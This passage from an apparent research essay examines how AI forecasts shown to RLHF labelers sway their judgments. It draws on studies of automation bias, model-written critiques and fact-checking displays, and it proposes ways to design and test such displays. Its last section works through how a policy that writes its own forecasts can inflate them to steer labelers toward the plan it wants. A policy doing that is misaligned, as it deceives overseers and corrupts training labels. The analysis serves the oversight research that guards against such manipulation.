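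The score's influence also varied with the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the control group's average, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. People can therefore give the same forecaster's predictions different weight depending on whom the predictions are about. Labelers might likewise give more weight to warnings about kinds of plans they already distrust, even if the warnings are equally accurate for every kind.

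### Four reasons to follow a forecast

A labeler whose judgment shifts toward a forecast could be doing any of four things, and the label may look the same in each case.

| Explanation | What the labeler does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | Gives the forecast as much weight as its accuracy deserves | The weight falls when the labeler learns that the forecaster is less accurate |
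| Anchoring | Starts from the displayed number and adjusts too little | A number that the labeler knows to be random still shifts the estimate |
| Automation bias | Follows the forecast despite contrary evidence | The labeler examines evidence that the forecast is wrong and follows it anyway |
| Saving effort | Copies the forecast to avoid examining the evidence | The labeler opens fewer files or spends less time, and does so less when accuracy pays better |

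The weight that rational updating calls for can be large. Suppose the labeler's and the forecaster's estimates are both right on average, with unrelated errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_F$. The most accurate weighted average gives the forecast a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_F^2}.$$

If the labeler's errors are typically 0.2 and the forecaster's 0.1, the best weight on the forecast is 0.8. A labeler who gave the forecast a weight of 0.5 would be underusing it, so a strong pull toward the forecast is not in itself a sign of bias.

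Anchoring biases a person toward a value because they saw it first, and the bias is strongest when the value is plausible. Automation bias can produce two kinds of error, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) defines in its study of a child-welfare hotline. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite information against it. A labeler makes an omission error if they approve a migration plan that has no backup because the forecast included no danger, and a commission error if they reject a sound plan because the forecast wrongly marked it as risky.

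The effort-saving explanation overlaps with the others. Skipping the evidence may be sensible if the forecaster is usually right and checking takes an hour, but a person who skips it will also miss any evidence against the prediction.

To distinguish good judgment from blind copying, an experiment needs some wrong forecasts, because copying a correct forecast gives the same answer as judging the case well. It also needs a control group that judges the same cases without forecasts, to show which ones people get wrong on their own.

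Even this design can mislead researchers who look only at the wrong forecasts. Suppose labelers working alone are right 70% of the time on every kind of case, and the forecaster is right 80% of the time. If the labelers always copy the forecaster, their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and copying is the best they can do if they can't tell the wrong forecasts from the right ones. Their accuracy rises to 100% where the forecast is right, but it falls to 0% where the forecast is wrong, which is severe over-reliance because they do worse on those cases with help than without it.

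Researchers need further tests to identify why a displayed prediction shifts labelers' judgments. They can tell some labelers that the forecaster is less accurate, show others a random number, and record which evidence labelers open before they answer.

### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Some striking evidence of over-reliance comes from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

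| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The two columns cover different mammograms, though, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

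The ten correct suggestions also gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Someone who initially thought every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after seeing them, expect the system to be right 11 times out of 12, or about 92% of the time. From then on, it was right 70% of the time. Part of the deference was therefore a reasonable response to a misleading track record. A forecaster can build up a similarly misleading record if labelers first see it on easy cases, or if it becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's plans.

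In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some scans contained a harmless structure that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time when working alone, but only 23.3% of the time when they could see the mark. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the figures are uncertain, but the comparison shows that the false mark itself changed the less experienced readers' judgments.

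People can also read the evidence correctly and still follow a wrong forecast. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested this with trainee doctors, who rated breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees rated the image correctly but changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. The trainees who followed the wrong estimate probably weren't saving effort, because they had examined the image well enough to rate it correctly. They may have thought the estimate reflected information the image didn't show, which would be rational updating, or they may have discounted their own reading, which would be automation bias.

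Green and Chen (2020) found in experiments that showing people risk scores can change how heavily they weigh risk against competing considerations (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*). In the migration example, displaying forecasts of 0.9 for plan A and 0.6 for plan B could make labelers pay less attention to plan A's eight hours offline. Even if both numbers were correct, the forecast would then influence the tradeoff that the developer needed people to decide.

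### Staff who overrode wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues' study is the main evidence on the other side. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. A tool introduced in 2016 shows the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest-risk cases, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. A software fault fed incorrect inputs into the tool, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

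The tool influenced decisions. Workers sent 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the high-risk rule for investigation before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterward. But they were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They sent 66% of all cases displayed as high-risk for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had placed in that group by mistake. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise.

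Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in that underestimated group, compared with 15% for the other families with displayed scores from 11 to 15. The workers had evidently noticed danger that the displayed score did not reflect. They were less consistent when the score was too high, and clearly resisted overestimates only in the top range.

The study was retrospective, and the fault did not affect cases at random. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. Many of the errors were small. Still, the workers faced real cases and had to justify some of their overrides to a supervisor, so the results are better evidence about everyday work than an experiment with hypothetical calls would be.

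The workers also had the means to catch the tool's mistakes. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had processed it incorrectly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. But a labeler who compares two migration plans may have only the text of the plans, which is also what the forecaster used. The labeler could disagree with the forecast but would often have no independent evidence that it was wrong.

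### Why the size of the pull varies

Experts in some institutions barely respond to the scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Applicants whose more favorable score was shown were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

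This experiment is a good test of the pull because it measures how much the particular number shown affects the officers' judgments. It does not show whether they were right to resist. The models predicted the chance of admission from the university's past decisions, so the officers mostly saw what officers like them would usually do. A forecast of whether a plan will work gives the labeler new information, and ignoring it could be a mistake.

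Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on their decisions, with no sign of over-reliance so far. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. Online labelers usually have less professional training, less information of their own and less responsibility for the result than judges, admissions officers and call workers, so the stronger effect on Green and Chen's participants is probably a better guide to how predictions would affect labelers.

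The average effect across many tasks fits the pattern in Green and Chen's experiment. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two in decision tasks and when the AI alone outperformed the people, but they tended to do better than either when the people alone outperformed the AI. An average over so many kinds of help can't predict the result for one interface, but it gives a developer reason to compare assisted labelers with the forecaster alone as well as with unassisted labelers.

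### An overconfident assistant that still helped

People can benefit even from a forecaster that was deliberately made worse. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult. One assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

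Both advanced assistants improved accuracy over the control group, by between 24% and 28%. Excluding one question that had an unusually large effect on these results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The overconfident assistant's bad habits therefore seem to have made it less helpful, but people were still more accurate with it than with the weaker model.

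That gap comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The control group also had assistance, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit over working alone. It doesn't show why the overconfident assistant helped, either. Participants may have picked up useful facts and ignored its exaggerated numbers, or they may have copied numbers that, though exaggerated, were still better than their own guesses. A labeler who sees only a probability next to a plan wouldn't get those facts.

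An average gain can also hide the recurring mistakes that reinforcement learning exploits. Developers therefore need separate results for right and wrong forecasts, and for each common kind of plan.

### Labels that move toward the model's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied labeling in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

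A control group received no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text that identified the source as AI, or as highlighted answers in the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and between 81% and 87% in the other groups, depending on the display. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and on 38% when the form already highlighted them.

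The suggestions did not save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt alone and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Their failure rate on simple comprehension questions did not change significantly, so they had not stopped reading altogether. This makes it less likely that they followed the suggestions purely to save effort, but they could have read each excerpt and still checked the suggestions only lightly.

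When labelers worked alone, the majority found four excerpts that mentioned people basing their decisions on data. When labelers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority found 19. A researcher using the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered far more to these New Yorkers than one using the unassisted labels would.

The assisted labels also made the models look much better. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The same GPT-4 suggestions scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen the suggestions. Llama 3.1's suggestions, also unchanged, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when graded against labels from people who had seen them.

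Because the task is subjective, the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse. The suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had missed, in which case adopting them was reasonable. A sharper test would use excerpts on which GPT-4 and Llama disagreed and check whether people's answers depended on which model's suggestions they saw, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues did with admissions scores.

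A displayed forecast is less direct than a suggested label, since the labeler still has to turn a predicted consequence into a choice. But if labelers choose plan A after seeing a forecast that it will succeed, their choice is still poor evidence that the forecast was right. To test the forecaster, the developer needs real outcomes, or at least labels from people who did not see the forecast.

### What a group loses by copying

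Developers often ask several people to label the same output so that their individual mistakes cancel. Suppose five labelers judge which of two plans is better. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309+0.360+0.168 \approx 0.837.$$

Now suppose all five see a forecast that is right 80% of the time and copy it. Each labeler is more accurate, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time, because all five make the same mistakes.

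| Number of labelers | Majority accuracy, independent judgments | Majority accuracy, everyone copies the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 80% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80% |

Copying the forecast works better than judging independently when there are one or three labelers, but worse when there are five or more. If nine labelers copy the forecast, the developer pays for nine labels that contain no more information than the forecast itself. The copied labels may look more reliable than independent ones because the labelers never disagree, and a reward model fitted to these unanimous votes will give the winning plan a larger lead.

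Partial copying does less harm. If each labeler copies the forecast with probability $q$ and otherwise judges independently, each is right with probability $0.7(1-q)$ when the forecast is wrong. A large enough group will outvote the wrong forecast as long as this probability exceeds one half, which requires $q$ to be below $2/7$, or about 29%. If labelers copy half the time, five of them reach 82.6% accuracy and nine reach 83.0%, but the accuracy of very large groups falls back to 80%.

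The developer can get more accurate decisions from the same labelers and forecaster by collecting the five labelers' judgments first and then combining them with the forecast. If the forecaster's mistakes are independent of the labelers', the best weight for each source is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for the forecast and $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ for each labeler. The forecast therefore counts for about 1.6 labelers, enough to overturn a 3–2 vote but not a 4–1 vote. The combined decision is right 88.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the labelers alone and 80% for the forecast alone.

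Schoenegger and colleagues checked whether their assistants made people's predictions so similar that the group's combined forecast got worse, and found no consistent evidence that they did. But their participants could choose whether to consult the assistant and what to ask it. Labelers who all see the same number beside the same plan are more likely to make similar judgments.

Labelers' judgments may not be independent even without a forecast. In the migration example, all ten labelers preferred plan B before they saw one. Adding more labelers with the same first impression would only have added votes for B. The forecast corrected the mistake because most of the labelers followed it.

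## Which forms of assistance make labels more accurate

What labelers see partly determines whether they catch a forecaster's mistakes or copy them. A display can contain a bare probability, the reasons for it, the evidence behind those reasons, or a case for each side. Researchers have compared such displays for people finding flaws in AI outputs or verifying facts. None of these studies displayed forecasts, so any conclusions about forecasts are inferences from other tasks.

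### Critiques that point out flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in an answer. They expected confirming a flaw to be easier for people than finding one. Labelers received a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. Half also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click.

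Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, but some of the critiques they adopted could have been wrong. To test whether the critiques made labelers more accurate, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and then check whether other labelers had found it. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques. The summary writers considered 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted labelers'. Since the assisted labelers made more criticisms, they also made more invalid ones.

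The critiques also lowered labelers' average rating of the model's own summaries, from 5.6 when they worked alone to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model can thus help people find faults in its own work. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognize some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw. They had first tried having labelers compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, so the result covers only part of what its labelers do.

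In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code by using RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention.

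CriticGPT caught substantially more of these planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial ones. Contractors who edited a draft by CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

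CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each setting, which was too expensive. They never trained a model on the assisted labels, and warned that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones that make RLHF less effective.

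The same tradeoff applies to a forecaster that lists possible dangers. A longer list is more likely to include the real danger, but it also gives the labeler more false alarms to dismiss. A list can also narrow what labelers check. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on error reports by AI judges, annotators reviewed only records in which a judge had reported at least one error. This saved a lot of work, but the resulting data is much better for measuring how many reported errors are real than how many errors the judges missed. A labeler who examines only the dangers in a forecast would likewise miss any that the forecaster left out.

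### Nine displays from one fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared displays more systematically. People checked the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, using the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

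The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then looked for a display that would improve people's judgments of the low-confidence sentences. To detect over-reliance, they separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, as Bridgers had described in the talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024). One group worked without the AI's output, and nine groups of about 72 people saw different parts of it. The table shows individual accuracy for most of these groups.

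| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse |
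| Opposed cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues don't state the 45%, but it follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

Selected evidence was the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. It was also the only one that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% ($p = 0.023$), but with nine displays tested, one such p-value could easily arise by chance. The evidence that verdicts shown with reasoning did harm is much stronger ($p < 0.001$). This harm occurred even though the instructions and the display both warned people that the AI could be wrong. It also persisted when people were offered a bonus for accuracy, so a wish to save effort probably doesn't explain all of it.

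The quotations did no harm, perhaps because a person can draw the right conclusion from an accurate quotation even when the AI's verdict is wrong.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share $p$, and suppose that people's accuracy in each column of the table stays the same as $p$ changes. Their average accuracy is then

$$0.793p + 0.640(1-p) \quad\text{with evidence}, \qquad 0.86p + 0.45(1-p) \quad\text{with evidence, reasoning and verdicts}.$$

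Adding reasoning and verdicts gives better results once $p$ exceeds about 0.74, but above about 0.76 the AI alone is more accurate than people with either display. So there is almost no range of $p$ in which a developer should both ask a person and show them the verdict. The assumption is crude, since sentences that are easy for the AI are probably easier for people too. Still, the calculation fits Jain and colleagues' later finding that matching the display to the AI's confidence brought no further improvement.

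### What practice did to the benefit

In another round, people again saw search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences.

The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% overstates how much the evidence helped, because the 89.3% came from the first round of the study and the later round was open to people who had already taken part and so had more practice. When the researchers compared practiced people with and without evidence, the combined system reached 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer had a significant effect. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% ($p = 0.004$).

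Sending low-confidence cases to people helped in every round, so the evidence for it is stronger than for any of the displays. A display that helps new labelers may not help experienced ones, or may make their labels less accurate. All the displays slowed people down, and those with search results or evidence took especially long to read. A developer would need to repeat the test as labelers gain experience, and compare the benefit with that of spending the same money on more unassisted labels.

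### Research that only confirms the answer

Showing people evidence helps only if they use it to test the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) examined what people do when they see the answer first.

Recchia and colleagues began with data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), which found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and that people did best when they sent none.

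This suggests that many of them followed a simple rule of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. If someone knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right about 75% of the others, this rule gives an accuracy of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.75$, or 82.5%, but it never catches a mistake on a question the person can't answer. Its advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The data don't prove that people followed this rule, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. On questions about a story, the number of messages had no clear relationship to accuracy.

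In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave their final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up to check its answer.

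The suggestions didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them ($p = 0.19$). Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. In both groups, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Some explained that they had concluded an answer was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

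Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it. Suppose research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should become

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 81\%$$

sure. But for the 30% of wrong answers that the research exposes, their confidence should fall to zero. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants made too much of finding no contradiction. Misleading sources could also have contributed, since GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve questions and everybody researched the same ones.

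The suggestions in the experiment were also mediocre. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. Other attempts to make people think harder have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Feedback was most accurate from people who saw "what-if" prompts, less accurate from those who saw no prompts, and least accurate from those who saw prompts about the plan's assumptions.

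Ten other people answered Recchia and colleagues' questions without any AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of those participants. Ten people are too few to establish much, but their scores fit the concern that seeing the same answer makes people's judgments more alike without improving them.

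People do catch AI mistakes in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of default judgments, which are court rulings against defendants who never responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. Assisted reviewers caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Checking a case against a list of requirements is probably easier than researching surgery from scratch.

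### Showing more than one answer

Showing people the case against the AI's answer is another way to keep them from settling on it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 192 people, who discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

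The opposed arguments made people more skeptical. After the conversation, the odds people gave to the model's preferred answer had grown about threefold if they had read both arguments and about fivefold if they had not. When that answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often ($p < 0.001$), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. But their final probabilities were less accurate across all questions, because the model was usually right and the extra skepticism usually lowered their confidence in a correct answer.

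Jain and colleagues' opposed cases had even less effect. They prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit of the AI's correct verdicts. People may have ignored the cases, because this display had twice as much text as the next longest one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the model's two most likely answers. On 122 questions for which the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right ($p = 0.006$). When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance, and people still adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. When the model was right, people who instead got help with parts of the task were 25.1 points less accurate than those shown the two answers.

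Showing alternatives can therefore limit the damage from a wrong answer, but these studies give little reason to expect it to help people identify the right one.

### Recording a judgment before the help appears

Labelers can also give their own judgment before they see any assistance. Jain and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as evidence that requiring people to decide first can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

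*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used this order in an annotation project at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labeled what a short sentence reveals about its speaker. For example, someone who says "my wife is smart" is probably an adult. Annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgment, because earlier work, including Schroeder and colleagues' study, had found that suggestions influence labels. A senior expert then reviewed some of the annotators' disagreements with the model.

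The model was still useful at that stage. Gao and colleagues compared the project's original human labels with the final ones on a sample that deliberately included many disagreements. The original labels were rarely wrong when they assigned a characteristic to the speaker, but for most characteristics they missed many cases, often about half. The model had identified some of these missed cases. The project used judgment-first ordering without comparing it with another order, so its results show that the procedure is practical but not how much bias it prevents.

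In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants gave a probability before they saw any AI output, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Most knew little about the subject and started close to guessing, so they had no firm opinion to defend. For labelers like these, an initial judgment may do little to keep the AI output from swaying them, but it gives the developer a record of what they thought beforehand.

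Recording each labeler's estimate before and after they see a forecast would let the developer measure how much weight that labeler gave it, whereas Green and Chen had to compare the averages of two groups. People sometimes change their minds just because they look twice, so a control group should give a second estimate without seeing a forecast.

Storing both judgments also lets the developer decide later how to combine them. If the forecaster proves unreliable on some kind of plan, the developer can use the first judgments for those plans instead of the revised ones.

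### A display for forecasts

These results are hard to apply to forecasts, mainly because nobody can check a forecast on the spot. A fact-checker can open the web page a quotation came from, and a programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, but a labeler can't look up whether a migration will succeed. The labeler may still be able to check the facts the forecaster based its prediction on.

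Suppose plan B allows eight hours to copy 4,000 gigabytes of data. The connection must then carry 500 gigabytes per hour, which it did on six of the last ten nights. This gives a forecast of 0.6 if the next migration takes place on a night like those ten. A labeler can check the amount of data, the time allowed and the record of connection speeds. A labeler who knows that the company will run a large backup that night has good reason to lower the forecast, but a display with only the 0.6 would not show that the backup matters.

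Applied to forecasts, the studies suggest the following order.

1. The labeler reads both plans, picks one and estimates each plan's chance of success.
2. The display adds the causal evidence for each forecast, such as the connection speeds, with links to the records.
3. It describes at least two outcomes for each plan. For plan B, the copy could finish by morning, or staff could arrive to find it incomplete and have to cancel the migration.
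4. It gives the probability of each outcome.
5. The labeler makes a revised choice, and the developer stores both choices and both sets of estimates.

Jain and colleagues' results support including evidence in the display. They varied what the display contained but not the order, so whether people examine evidence more carefully when the number comes later is untested here. Support for describing several outcomes is mixed. The long two-sided display failed, which is a reason to keep the descriptions short.

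The probability is the most debatable part. One argument for leaving it out is that it resembles the verdicts and confidence scores that caused over-reliance. But Green and Chen's participants would mostly have made better predictions by following the risk score more closely, so hiding a good forecast also reduces accuracy. The developer could show the probability to some labelers and only the evidence to others, then compare their choices once real outcomes are known.

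Routing by confidence could also work for forecasts. When the forecaster is confident and reliable, the developer would use its prediction of which plan is more likely to succeed. Labelers would judge the remaining cases, as well as tradeoffs such as downtime. This works only if the forecaster's confidence matches its accuracy, which the developer can check only by carrying out some of the plans.

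### Planting wrong forecasts

A developer can also measure reliance by inserting forecasts that it knows to be wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) used this kind of test in a creativity task, in which people listed alternative uses for an object. An AI assistant offered them suggestions, half of which were plausible and ten of which were impossible. The study measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person submitted.

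To test whether forecasts mislead labelers, the developer needs plans with known outcomes, such as migrations already run on a test copy of the database. The developer could take a good plan and a bad plan, swap their forecasts, and show the pair to some labelers while others judge the same pair without forecasts. If 60% choose the bad plan with the swapped forecasts and 25% choose it without forecasts, the swapped forecasts misled about 35% of labelers. With 100 labels in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious problem but too large to compare two similar displays.

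The developer must keep these labels out of the training data. Planting errors also makes the forecaster look less reliable. If it normally ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the developer plants a wrong ranking in 5% of pairs, labelers see a correct ranking only 85.5% of the time. Labelers who notice the errors may distrust its real forecasts, so the developer should plant only as many errors as the measurement needs.

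The planted errors also have to resemble the forecaster's real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs that labelers had already reported. Planted forecast errors could just as easily be easier to catch than real ones. Most labelers would reject a forecast that gives a 0.9 chance of success to a plan that deletes the database before copying it, and the developer would conclude that they check forecasts carefully. A better test would reuse forecasts that the forecaster got wrong.

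## How a policy can earn approval through the forecasts it supplies

A policy that supplies or influences the forecasts gets more approval when they are too favorable. Training can therefore produce wrong forecasts without anyone knowing, whereas a developer who plants wrong forecasts knows which ones are wrong.

### Inflated forecasts for the migration plans

In the migration example, honest forecasts of 0.9 for plan A and 0.6 for plan B led a labeler with first guesses of 0.6 and 0.7 to pick A at a weight of $w = 0.5$. Now suppose the policy writes its own forecasts and gives both plans 0.95. The labeler's estimates become

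$$A:\ 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.775, \qquad B:\ 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.825.$$

The labeler picks B again, so the gain from forecasting is lost. The labeler's confidence in B has also risen from 0.7 to 0.825.

For other weights, the estimates are $0.6 + 0.35w$ for A and $0.7 + 0.25w$ for B, which leaves B ahead by $0.1(1-w)$.

| Weight on the forecast | Choice with honest forecasts | Estimate for A, both forecasts 0.95 | Estimate for B, both forecasts 0.95 | Choice |
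|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.25 | tie | 0.69 | 0.76 | B |
| 0.5 | A | 0.78 | 0.83 | B |
| 0.75 | A | 0.86 | 0.89 | B |
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.95 | tie |

Two identical forecasts contain no information about which plan is better, so the labeler's first impression decides at every weight below 1.

Inflating only one forecast can do more harm. Suppose a labeler would correctly prefer plan A without forecasts, rating it 0.7 and plan B 0.6, but then sees an honest forecast of 0.9 for A and an inflated 0.95 for B. The labeler's estimates become $0.7 + 0.2w$ for A and $0.6 + 0.35w$ for B, so the labeler switches to the worse plan if $w$ is above two thirds. Every 0.1 that the policy adds to a forecast adds $0.1w$ to the labeler's estimate, so inflation raises estimates most for the labelers who would benefit most from honest forecasts.

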